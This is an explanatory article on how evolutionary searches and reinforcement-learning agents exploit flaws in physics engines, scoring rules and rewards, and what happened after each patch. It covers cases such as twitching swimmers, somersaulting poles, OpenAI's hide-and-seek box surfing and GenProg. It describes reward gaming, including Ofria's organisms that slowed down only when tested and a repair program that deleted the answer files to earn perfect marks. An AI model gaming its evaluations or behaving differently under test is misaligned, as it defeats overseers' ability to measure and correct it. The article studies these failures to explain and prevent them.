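# What happens after game and physics engine exploits are patched

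## What is an engine exploit, and what does patching one involve?

A physics engine is software that computes how simulated bodies move, collide and push on each other. Video games use physics engines, as do the simulators in which researchers train robots and evolve artificial creatures. An exploit is a way to score or win that relies on an unintended flaw, such as a gap in a wall's collision check or a rounding error that adds speed. Human players find exploits by accident or through repeated attempts. Since the 1990s, researchers have also seen programs that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds find them, often winning through a flaw instead of the skill the researchers intended. To patch an exploit, developers change the engine, the game's rules or the reward so that it no longer works. They then run the program again, and sometimes it finds a new exploit.

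### What an engine does in each time step

An engine divides simulated time into short time steps and recomputes positions and forces after each one, rather than following motion continuously. The *Simulation* chapter of the manual for Box2D, a two-dimensional game engine, recommends 60 steps per second. Robot simulators usually use shorter steps of 2 to 4 milliseconds.

The work inside a step has a fixed order. In MuJoCo's *Computation*, the developers of that engine, which many robotics researchers use, set it out stage by stage. From the joint positions, the engine works out where every body is and lists the pairs that touch or overlap. This is collision detection. It then adds up gravity, springs, drag and motor forces, and finds the acceleration each body would have if nothing were in its way. A solver next computes the contact forces that keep bodies from sinking into one another, and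 corrects the accelerations. Last comes integration, which moves everything forward by one step. The simplest rule for that, explicit Euler, is

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_t$$

where $h$ is the time step, $q$ position, $v$ velocity and $a$ acceleration.

The rule treats velocity and acceleration as constant during the step, which they rarely are, and the error can add energy from nowhere. Take a weight bobbing on a frictionless spring at $\omega$ radians per second. Putting it through the two equations multiplies its energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$ at every step, where a real spring would gain nothing. At 60 steps per second, a weight that bobs once a second nearly doubles its energy each second. One that bobs five times a second gains about 27% per step. So fast, jerky motion gets the largest subsidy. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity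 of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve digital creatures and machines, describe a case of exactly this. Karl Sims, who evolved block-built virtual creatures in 1994, started with a simple Euler method, and some of his swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. (MuJoCo's developers leave explicit Euler out. They update the position with the new velocity instead of the old one, which they call strictly better.)

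A basic physics engine detects collisions by checking for overlaps at each time step, so it can miss collisions that happen between steps. With a time step of a sixtieth of a second, a ball moving at 60 metres per second travels one metre per step, so it can be in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next. Game programmers call this tunnelling. Box2D prevents it by sweeping each moving shape along its path, but by default it does this only against fixed objects, not between moving bodies, to keep the game fast.

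Engines take the same kind of shortcut with contact forces. The simulator in *Evolution Gym* (2022), a benchmark for evolving soft robots, pushes overlapping bodies apart in proportion to how deeply they overlap. It computes that force once before each step and then holds it constant, because recomputing it is slow. Friction is even harder to compute. Its standard formulation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and MuJoCo's developers complain that many popular engines rely on poorly documented shortcuts. Smaller steps reduce many of these errors but slow the simulation. Many engine flaws are therefore deliberate shortcuts, which do no harm until a body moves in a way the developers did not expect.

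Others are plain mistakes. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced one to a fixed size cutoff in the PhysX engine. In their tests, a robot arm would place a can correctly in a basket, and the can would then shoot out. PhysX ignores triangles smaller than the cutoff when it measures the distance between shapes, and small pieces of the basket's thin wall were below that size. PhysX therefore registered an overlap of about 21.5 millimetres between a can and a wall that were not touching. It removed the whole overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which required a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

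In that case the flaw lowered the robot's score, so it was not an exploit. But a search that scored how far the can flew would benefit from the same false push. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, warns that learning can favour behaviour that depends on overlapping bodies, jitter or contacts that stick when they should slide, and that the time step, collision shapes and solver settings determine which of these flaws are present.

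### Engine, rules or reward

Fixing the problem with the can in the basket requires changing the engine, so Zhou and colleagues lowered the threshold to the value used in a later PhysX release. In the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, the number of episodes with such an ejection fell from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on a bowl-stacking task.

Some flaws lie in a game's rules, meaning what the game allows, where its objects stand and how an episode ends. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin in which students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The bug was in the opponents' code, but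 a rule limiting how far away a player may move would have closed the exploit, so developers don't always have to fix a flaw where it occurs.

The reward is the number that the search is designed to raise, and it can be wrong even when the engine and the rules work perfectly. *Genetic Robots*, a programmer's first-hand account, describes an attempt to evolve robots whose muscles worked together to pull them along the ground. The programmer first scored the robots on how well they crossed a room, and evolution produced a tall stick that fell over. The programmer then scored them on how quickly they touched one wall and then the other, and got a very wide robot that collapsed, hitting the right wall and then the left. The physics worked correctly both times. Next, the programmer removed the walls, which changed the world instead of the score.

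### Why a search finds flaws

Here, a search is any automatic process that tries many behaviours and keeps those that score best. An evolutionary search might start with a population of a few hundred random controllers for a simulated walking robot and give each a score, called its fitness, such as the distance it walks before it falls. The program discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, sometimes mixing two parents, and repeats this for many generations.

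Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, usually with one learner, called the agent. The agent acts in the simulated world and receives a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the learned rule by which it chooses actions, to make rewarded behaviour more likely. This repeats over many episodes, each a complete play of the game, with some randomness in the actions so that the agent keeps trying new things. The line between RL and evolutionary methods is loose, and some researchers count the evolution of neural networks as a kind of RL.

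In both, the score is the only information the search receives about what the designer wants. If a behaviour that relies on a bug scores ten and one that doesn't scores nine, the search favours the first, even though it has no way to recognise bugs or cheating. Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task, so a search may well find the loophole first. Simulations also often run much faster than real time, so a search can try far more variations than a human tester would, including ones no tester would think of. Once a variation triggers a flaw by accident and scores slightly higher, the search copies and varies it, developing it into a technique.

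### One round of patching

A round is one pass through finding an exploit, fixing it and searching again. It usually goes like this:

1. The search returns a score that looks too good, or that comes too early.
2. Someone watches the behaviour that earned it.
3. They trace the cause to the engine, the rules or the reward.
4. They change something at one of those places.
5. They run the search again and look at what scores best now.

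Robert Feldt's 1997 work, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, shows how an exploit can be traced to its cause. Feldt was evolving software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect landings almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. In the simulator, a force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. An enormous braking force therefore appeared to put no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, and earned a perfect score.

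Tracing the cause can be the slow part, because a video shows an object flying off but not what launched it. Zhou and colleagues recorded every physics step and replayed the episode exactly. They then replayed the same actions with one solver setting changed so that the engine removed the overlap more gently. This time the can ended up in the basket, so the engine's push had to be the cause.

The anecdote about Feldt stops at the diagnosis, which is common. Researchers have mostly treated such episodes as a nuisance, as Lehman and colleagues complain, so they fixed the bug and wrote about something else. Steps four and five often get only a sentence or two. The collection also includes only 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, a selection the organisers call a "greatest hits", so it can show what happens after a patch but not how often.

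### A complete round: NERO

One of those anecdotes, about the video game NERO, covers a whole round. In NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), developed at the University of Texas at Austin, the player trains a squad of robots and then sends it into battle. The team began work in October 2003 and, according to the university's *Project NERO*, built the game on Torque, a commercial engine licensed from GarageGames.

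Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen's *The NERO Real-time Video Game* describes robots that evolve while the player watches. The player puts enemies, gun turrets and walls on a training field and sets sliders, which act as the fitness function, to reward or punish behaviour such as approaching an enemy or hitting a target. Every few ticks of the game clock, the program replaces one of the worst robots with a child of two of the best. The population can be as small as 30, so new habits spread quickly enough to see. Each robot's neural network controls only its direction of movement and whether it fires.

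Those controls don't include climbing. Players are supposed to put up walls so that the robots learn to find their way around obstacles, but during development the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the vertical walls and over. This made the walls, and that whole part of the training, pointless. Lehman and colleagues attribute the climbing to a little-known bug in Torque. After the team closed the loophole and ran evolution again, the robots went back to walking around the walls.

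Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, who both worked on NERO, are among the collection's co-authors, so the story comes from people who were there. However, they told it more than ten years later and in only a few sentences. In an earlier version, quoted in Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018), the loophole was "apparently" a Torque bug. The later version drops that qualifier. The story also omits what the team changed. They could have corrected Torque's handling of walls, added a rule to NERO that keeps robots on the ground, or taken points from any robot that left it. Each of these would have stopped the wiggle, but a points penalty would have left the bug in place for a robot that gained more from climbing than it lost.

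NERO is a single round with a small population, and its good outcome is consistent with two accounts of what patching does. In the first, an engine has a limited stock of exploits, each patch removes one, and after enough rounds the search finds only the play the designers wanted. In the second, a patch removes only the exploit that was easiest to find, and the next search finds a subtler one that is rarer or harder to recognise as an exploit. Telling the two apart requires longer runs of rounds, such as those in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment and at game studios that use learning agents as testers.

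## Which exploits in evolution experiments ended with one fix, and which came back?

NERO's robots stopped climbing walls after one repair. Lehman and colleagues collected five more cases in which the experimenters recorded what they changed, what the next search found, or both. One of these exploits ended after the first fix and another after the second. In two other cases, the next search found a new exploit, and the collection mentions no repair that ended it. The fifth account describes the patch but not what happened afterward.

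### Free energy from a twitch

Karl Sims evolved his block creatures in populations of about 300 on a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer. He evolved both their bodies, made of rigid blocks connected by joints, and the networks of simple functions that drove the joints. For swimming, he switched off gravity, added drag on every moving surface and scored the creatures on speed. The twitching swimmers got their extra speed from energy that explicit Euler integration wrongly added to the simulation. The weight on a spring shows where that energy comes from and which repairs would stop it.

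Let $x$ be the weight's displacement, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its angular frequency, so that the spring accelerates it by $-\omega^2 x$. One Euler step of length $h$ gives

$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

The energy per unit of mass is $\tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$. Putting the new values into the bracket gives

$$v'^2 + \omega^2x'^2 = (v - h\omega^2x)^2 + \omega^2(x + hv)^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$$

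The cross terms $-2h\omega^2xv$ and $+2h\omega^2xv$ cancel, leaving the old energy times a factor greater than one, whatever the weight's position and speed.

With $\omega = 10$, about 1.6 swings a second, and $h = 0.01$ seconds, the energy grows by a factor of 1.01 per step and 2.7 over the 100 steps in a second. Halving the step lowers the factor per step to 1.0025, but a second now takes 200 steps, so the energy still grows by a factor of 1.65 in one second and 2.7 in two. The growth over $t$ seconds is roughly $e^{h\omega^2t}$, so halving $h$ only halves the exponent. With the halved step, the energy of a weight that swings 1.4 times as fast grows at the original rate.

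This probably explains why the exploit worked best with small parts. Sims's joints pushed back like springs when a part swung past its limit, and for a given spring $\omega^2$ is the stiffness divided by the mass. Halving the mass therefore doubles the exponent.

Water complicates the picture, because drag takes energy out while Euler puts it in. If drag adds an acceleration of $-cv$, the factor per step becomes

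$$1 - hc + h^2\omega^2$$

and the weight gains energy only when $\omega^2$ is greater than $c/h$. With $c = 0.5$ and $h = 0.01$, anything above $\omega \approx 7$ gains. Halving the step moves that line up to 10. The weight in the example now sits exactly on it and gains nothing, so a developer who tested the shorter step on the creature that had prompted it would conclude that the free energy was gone. A weight with $\omega = 15$ would still multiply its energy by nearly 1.9 every second, and a search that rewards speed will favour any mutation in that direction.

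There is a better repair, and it costs nothing, which is MuJoCo's rule of moving the weight with the new velocity:

$$v' = v - h\omega^2x, \qquad x' = x + hv'$$

Mathematicians call this rule symplectic. Without drag, the quantity $v^2 + \omega^2x^2 - h\omega^2xv$ now keeps exactly the same value from step to step, so the energy can vary by about 5% either way in the example but can't keep climbing. With drag, the energy falls, as it should. This holds only while $h\omega$ is below 2. If the weight swings faster than that, its simulated swings grow without bound. Below that limit, a search has no steady energy gain to exploit, because the reordered update removed the cause of the gain, which the shorter step had only reduced.

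Lehman and colleagues don't name the rule that replaced Euler in Sims's simulator, but by the time Sims published in 1994, he was using a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method. This method samples the accelerations at several points within each step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. It typically took between one and five steps for each thirtieth of a second. The method is not symplectic, so it reduced the flaw without removing it, but the remaining energy error is only around a millionth per second for the weight with $\omega = 10$ and $h = 0.01$. A creature that twitched faster caused a larger error, which shortened the step. This mostly prevented creatures from regaining the exploit by twitching faster, as they could if the step were simply halved.

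### Creatures that hit themselves

The jumpers in the same project exploited a flaw in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who wrote about Sims's work, describes creatures that grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, which she traces to a bug in how the simulated world conserved momentum. This may or may not be the same bug. In either case, when one part of a body strikes another, the two forces should be equal and opposite, so they should not move the body as a whole. If the code makes them slightly unequal, the creature can move by hitting itself.

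The collection also omits what Sims changed in the collision code. His published simulator had several related safeguards. It shortened the time step whenever a new overlap would have exceeded a tolerance. Before scoring a creature, it ran a short simulation to push apart any parts that began inside one another, and it discarded creatures whose parts still overlapped.

With both flaws patched, the creatures evolved movements that obeyed the simulated physics. Swimmers paddled, wagged tails or wound through the water like snakes. Walkers hobbled, crept like inchworms, hopped or rocked forward by wagging an appendage in the air. Jumping produced less variety. Sims looked fairly hard, running many separate evolutions of 50 to 100 generations and inspecting the most successful creatures from each. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, also points to a reel of "bloopers" with the cheats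 he had found. In a passage that Hayles quotes, he wrote that any bug that leaks energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

One exploit in Sims's experiments returned, and it didn't depend on a bug. On land, the first creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some with a somersault at the end, because falling turned their height into speed. Sims fixed this by running the simulation with no friction or muscle force until each creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then starting its score. This removed the stored energy from any body shape, including ones he hadn't seen. In a separate experiment, where two creatures competed for a cube, tall bodies evolved again and fell onto the cube before the opponent could reach it. The first fix was for the walking test, and height gave a different advantage in this contest, so Sims made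 taller creatures start further back.

### Soft robots that set their own time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues extended Sims's work to soft robots made of small cells. Some cells contracted like muscle, and others gave stiff or soft support. To save computing time, their simulator based the length of its time steps on the number of cells in each robot. Robots with many cells were expected to be less stable, so they got shorter steps than robots with few cells.

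The robots evolved to be tiny. The simulator gave a robot with only a few cells a time step long enough for its bottom cells to pass into the floor between collision checks. The engine then pushed the cells out, which sent the robot upward, and it vibrated quickly across the ground.

The amount of free energy depends heavily on the time step $h$. Suppose the engine pushes the cell out of the floor like a spring of stiffness $k$, as many simulators do. A cell that sinks slowly to a depth $d$ does work $\tfrac12kd^2$ against the spring and gets only that energy back. A cell that is above the floor at one step and $d$ below it at the next has done no such work, but the spring still adds the same energy as it pushes the cell out. At a downward speed $u$ the cell can get at most $uh$ deep in one step, so it gains at most $\tfrac12ku^2h^2$, and doubling the step quadruples this limit.

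The team changed three settings. They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, which removes some of the energy it gains from the push. They raised the minimum size of a robot so that it couldn't get the longest time steps by shrinking. They also adjusted the calculation of the time step so that cells sank in less. As Lehman and colleagues describe them, none of these changes stops the engine from adding energy for an overlap that the robot used no energy to create.

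The account doesn't describe what the next search found, so it's unknown whether that mattered. The collection shows soft robots from the same system that crawl like inchworms, with opposing muscle groups, and others that gallop on stiff, bone-like legs, but it's unclear whether those runs came after the patch. If they did, the patch was good enough for its purpose, though a small free push at each footfall would be hard to see in a gallop.

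Cheney's simulator and Sims's both varied the time step to save computation. Sims's set the step from the error a movement was causing, so a creature couldn't combine a long step with a violent movement. Cheney's set it from the number of cells, a proxy for stability that evolution could change.

### A jump score that paid for somersaults

Peter Krčah, at Charles University in Prague, evolved creatures to jump as high as possible in a different simulator from Sims's, and the way jumps were scored caused a problem. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) proposes a search algorithm that evolves bodies and neural controllers together. The algorithm starts with minimal structures, lets them grow, and divides the population into species to protect new designs from early competition.

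Krčah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally a tall, motionless tower won because its centre of gravity started high. Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground, so a motionless tower would score almost nothing.

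In the next set of experiments, some scores improved nearly tenfold. The creatures with these scores were extremely tall, and when Krčah watched them, he found that they weren't jumping. Each had a long, thin pole with a few large blocks at the top for a head. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air as it turned over. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so the whole length of the pole counted as a jump.

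The new score removed the tower, but a long body could still earn height without leaving the ground. Sims had also scored his jumpers on the height of their lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a somersaulting pole earns very little, because some part of it is on or near the floor nearly all the time. Krčah's version picked one block at the start and tracked that block throughout. Asking what a long pole would score if it tipped over would have exposed the flaw without running a search, although that is much easier to ask after seeing one do it.

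The anecdote ends with the somersault. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether Krčah changed the score a third time.

### Programs that slowed down under test

Charles Ofria, at Michigan State University, worked with digital organisms, which are short computer programs that mutate as they copy themselves. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Because Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to cope with a high mutation rate, he wanted to hold the copying rate constant, so that any remaining change would come from robustness to mutation.

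Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise.

The test environment gave every organism the same inputs. Some evolved not to copy when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and returned to the population, where the inputs differed and they copied at full speed. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

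Ofria first tried to fix the test by giving it the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms could no longer recognise the test by its inputs, so they evolved to randomly perform or skip the tasks that made them faster. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test.

A simplified calculation shows why it helps to perform the task only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability $p$. It passes the checkpoint with probability $1 - p$ and then gets a share $p$ of the speed gain, so its expected benefit is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is zero if the organism always or never performs the task, and highest when $p = 1/2$.

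Ofria's second repair, which worked, dropped the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and, as the population ran, eliminated any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Behaving randomly did not protect an organism, because there was no longer a single test in which it could happen to look slow.

Randomisation, which had failed in Ofria's experiment, worked in another experiment in the collection. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were evolving neural networks that had to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. They were surprised to find strong performers that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by reversing whatever had happened last time. Randomising the order ended the exploit because it depended entirely on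 the alternation, and networks then had to look at the objects. Ofria's organisms were exploiting the broader difference between a single test and a whole life, and the fixed inputs were just the easiest way to do it.

### Carbon atoms on one point

William Punch, also at Michigan State, worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of sixty atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search tried arrangements and kept those with the lowest energy according to the model.

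The algorithm returned arrangements with very low energies because it had put every atom at the same point in space. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model hadn't caught the case. The physicists patched the model so that atoms could no longer overlap. The next search again returned very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, which Lehman and colleagues don't name. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

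A good model could fail like this because physicists would normally check it against arrangements that carbon might plausibly take, and nobody had a reason to test it with sixty atoms in one place. A search for low energy goes wherever the model's energies are lowest, and if the model is badly wrong in some untested region, the energies there may be lower than any real arrangement could have. The patch corrected one such region, but it didn't show how many others there were, and two rounds are too few to guess.

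### The rounds side by side

| Case | What the search exploited | What the experimenter changed | What the next search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, swimming | Energy from Euler errors when small parts twitched | The integration rule | Paddlers and water snakes |
| Sims, jumping | A collision error that threw creatures upward | The collision code (details unknown) | Ordinary jumpers |
| Cheney | A long time step that let cells sink into the floor | Ground damping, minimum size, step calculation | Unknown |
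| Krčah | Tall towers that stood still | The part of the body whose height counted | Somersaulting poles, with no later fix on record |
| Ofria, first round | Fixed inputs that gave the test away | The inputs, which became random | Organisms that performed tasks part of the time |
| Ofria, second round | The chance of looking slow in a single test | The measurement, now along each lineage | No further exploit on record |
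| Punch, first round | A model that allowed atoms to coincide | A rule against coinciding atoms | Low energies that broke another law |
| Punch, second round | The second gap in the model | Nothing | The physicists had left |

### Why some cases closed

The exploits that ended with one fix seem to be those where the fix removed the cause instead of blocking one instance, but this explanation is only useful if the cause can be identified before anyone knows whether the fix worked. For the spring, a calculation can do this before any search runs. Without drag, a shorter Euler step still leaves an energy gain at every frequency, while a reordered update leaves no steady gain at any frequency the step can handle. The other cases have no such formula, but we can still ask whether a proposed fix would hold for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

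Ofria's lineage rule passes because it acts directly on the copying rate, which he wanted to hold constant, in the environment where the organisms lived, and it works however an organism gets faster. His random inputs don't pass because they removed one way of telling the test from that environment but left the two separate. Krčah's second score fails for any long body that can tip over. The carbon patch covered only one kind of impossible arrangement. Cheney's changes fall in between, so the question doesn't lead to a clear prediction for them.

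Whether a fix lasts also depends on how much better the exploit scores than legitimate behaviour. A search keeps an exploit only while it scores higher, so a fix can end a case without removing the flaw if it makes the exploit score lower than proper swimming or walking. Sims's creatures could get quite far without exploits. Krčah's creatures that jumped properly reached 7 centimetres, while a pole reached nearly ten times that, so even a much weaker somersault would still have won. In the carbon search, real arrangements had to compete with energies that no real arrangement could reach.

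Some exploits end because experimenters keep working on them, as happened with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Asked to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and all its competitors. When the experimenters limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or banning certain behaviour "eventually" led to properly repaired programs in each case, but they don't say how many attempts that took.

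We can't tell how often a fix holds from five stories told by the experimenters themselves. The collection is a selection of the best stories, and a patch that works makes a dull one, so it may well overstate how often exploits return. Ordinary papers tend to understate it. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers conventionally report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, which hides the failed rounds. "Closed" also means only that the experimenter stopped noticing exploits among the winners, and a creature that got 2% of its speed from a leftover integration error would just look like a good swimmer.

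### Sims's creatures on a different engine

Other people rebuilt Sims's system, which gives further evidence of how far Sims's repairs carried over to later versions. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, which describes a project that followed his, reports that Sims found physics the hardest part of the code to write and that it took more than 95% of the computer's time. He recommended using a ready-made physics library, and the project chose MathEngine, a commercial engine.

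In 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey used the same engine to rebuild Sims's system on ordinary PCs, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Most of the design was identical to his, including the population of 300 and the 50 to 100 generations. Their time step was generally 0.05 seconds, 1.5 to 7.5 times as long as Sims's usual steps.

Physics problems came back even though Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces at the joints. Creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at the step size used, and numerical errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. The paper doesn't report whether these creatures scored well before they broke apart, but most runs scored the movement of the centre of mass, which wrong velocities could easily have shifted.

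Taylor and Massey worked around MathEngine's limits instead of repairing them. The engine issued warnings when a simulation was close to failing, so their program counted the warnings for each creature and stopped the evaluation of any that passed a threshold. It also checked for signs that a creature had already exploded, such as very high velocities, and discarded those creatures. Taylor and Massey found a later version of MathEngine much more stable, but every engine they had tried was weak in some situations, and they expected an evolutionary search to run into those weaknesses almost inevitably. They advised building in such checks whichever engine one used.

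Sims's fixes to the score worked only a little better in the rebuilt system. Some swimmers there pushed once at the start and then drifted to a halt, which was enough to beat nearly everything else in the early generations. Sims had seen the same behaviour and had given more weight to speed near the end of the test, apparently with success. When Taylor and Massey tried this kind of score, it helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck on one-push swimmers fairly often.

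Other creatures began folded up and unfolded in one direction during the test, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried other measures, such as the distance covered by the body part that moved least. They thought a careful enough score could presumably detect every unwanted behaviour, but listing everything a creature must not do would have defeated much of the purpose of their system, which was to produce creatures from a high-level description of what was wanted.

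## What did hide-and-seek agents do when a trick was closed off?

In Sims's contest for a cube, two creatures evolved against each other, and tall bodies that fell over became useful again. Competition can also end a trick without a repair, because the opponent may learn to block it. OpenAI ran a much larger contest of this kind in 2019. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo engine. The agents found several flaws. The hiders learned to defend against one, and the researchers changed the reward to stop another.

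### The game

Each episode lasts 240 time steps and has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. The program lays out rooms and walls at random. For the first 96 steps, the seekers can't act and nobody earns a reward. After that, hiders get +1 while all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

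Each agent is a sphere that can simultaneously push itself in any horizontal direction and turn, grab the closest object within a short reach, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects in a 135-degree cone in front of it unless something blocks the view.

The agents train by self-play, so the same policy plays both sides and improves at both. Each team therefore always faces opponents about as skilled as it is, and whatever one team learns becomes a new problem for the other.

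### Six stages

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After another 10 million episodes, the hiders learned to use the preparation time to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there, and they built the fort somewhere else.

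Baker and colleagues expected the game to end there, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. But after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers started taking a box to a locked ramp. They climbed the ramp, got onto the box, rode it to the hiders' shelter and jumped inside. The hiders responded to this "box surfing", as the researchers called it, by locking every box before they built their shelter.

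These episode counts are rough. The intervals above put the ramp defence at about 110 million episodes, but Baker and colleagues elsewhere give 132.3 million for their default model. A press summary, *Ready or Not*, puts the start of surfing at around 450 million. The order of the stages is better established, because the researchers plotted the same order for three training runs with different seeds.

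### How an agent rides a box

A person standing on a box can't slide it along by pulling on it, because their feet push it back as hard as their hands pull it forward. To move, they have to push against the floor.

OpenAI's agents don't push against anything. When an agent chooses to move, the program applies a force directly to its body, whether or not it is touching the ground, and applies no opposite force to whatever is underneath. Grabbing supplies the rest of the trick. While an agent holds a box, the engine keeps the two together like a weld, at the distance and angle they had when the grab began. The rule doesn't exclude the box that the agent is standing on. Agent and box then move as one body:

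$$(m_a + m_b)\,a = F - \mu\,(m_a + m_b)\,g$$

Here $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the masses of the agent and the box, $a$ is their acceleration, $F$ is the agent's push, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between box and floor, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The box slides whenever the push exceeds friction. Dragging a box puts the same total weight on the floor, so if agents and boxes have similar friction, surfing takes about as much force as dragging.

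The flaw comes from combining the grab with a push that works anywhere, not from MuJoCo itself. OpenAI's *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* adds grabbing and locking on top of the engine. The most obvious repair, letting agents push themselves only while touching something, would not stop surfing, because a surfing agent is touching the box. Requiring contact with the floor would stop it, but agents would also lose their push on ramps, and climbing ramps is part of the game. A narrower rule could stop agents from grabbing the box beneath them. Alternatively, the program could push the supporting object backward with equal force, as feet do.

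OpenAI's researchers left the flaw in place in the runs they reported. Surfing remained possible until the end of training, and only the hiders stopped it, by locking the boxes.

### An opponent's counter-move and a developer's patch

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* compares the game to a scaled-down arms race. A patch differs from anything the hiders could do because a developer can remove a weapon from the game, which neither side in an arms race can do to the other.

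A patch applies in every episode without any effort from the players, but the hiders had to repeat their defence each time, with 96 steps to lock up to nine boxes and two ramps and build a fort. A seeker with a ramp to climb needs only one unlocked box to get past this defence. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes during the preparation phase than a lone hider. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence, and Baker and colleagues think the likely reason is that one or two hiders often ran out of time. The falling reward doesn't fit *Ready or Not*'s description of locking everything as the "final, unbeatable strategy".

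The counter-move also had the advantage that nobody had to diagnose the exploit, whereas Feldt had to trace the cause of his perfect landings. The hiders learned to lock boxes without any representation of why boxes could carry riders, because surfing reduced their reward and locked boxes stopped the loss. This works only if an exploit hurts another learner that can respond. Krčah's jumping creatures had no opponent, so he had to notice the somersaults himself.

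A counter-move, like a narrow patch, can leave an opening. The seekers had been moving the ramps to use them, so the hiders first defended themselves by locking the ramps in place. But the seekers could still use a locked ramp by bringing a box to it. Halving the time step in the spring simulation left a similar opening.

Whether the agents found surfing depended on the map. Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven settings with different amounts of randomness. All six stages, including surfing, appeared in the three settings with random walls. Without walls, teams of one to three agents got through four stages, and single agents only two. The researchers list changes to team sizes, boxes, starting positions and walls, but none to the rules for moving and grabbing, so the flaw that allowed surfing was presumably present in all seven settings and would have gone unnoticed in four. Longer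 training might have exposed it in those four too, because the researchers used the same batch size in every setting, and larger-scale training brings out later stages.

### Tricks that were not among the six stages

OpenAI's post about the experiment has a section on surprising behaviours, where the researchers write that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. The section's videos show four such behaviours, and Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents* reproduces their captions. Of the four, only box surfing appears among the six stages.

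The seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, which could presumably take them over a fort without the usual climb. OpenAI's caption doesn't explain the cause. The seeker may have become wedged between the ramp and the wall so that the bodies overlapped, and the solver then pushed them apart too hard. A similar push in the PhysX engine threw a can out of a basket, although the overlap there wasn't real. This explanation is only a guess, because MuJoCo handles contacts differently from PhysX.

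The hiders learned to abuse the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, though the caption doesn't explain how. Removing a ramp is a better defence than locking it, because seekers could still climb a locked ramp, and they later did so to get onto the boxes they surfed. With both ramps gone, the seekers would have had nothing to climb, and the hiders wouldn't have needed to lock every box. A search that found both the exploit and the legitimate defence would therefore probably have favoured the exploit.

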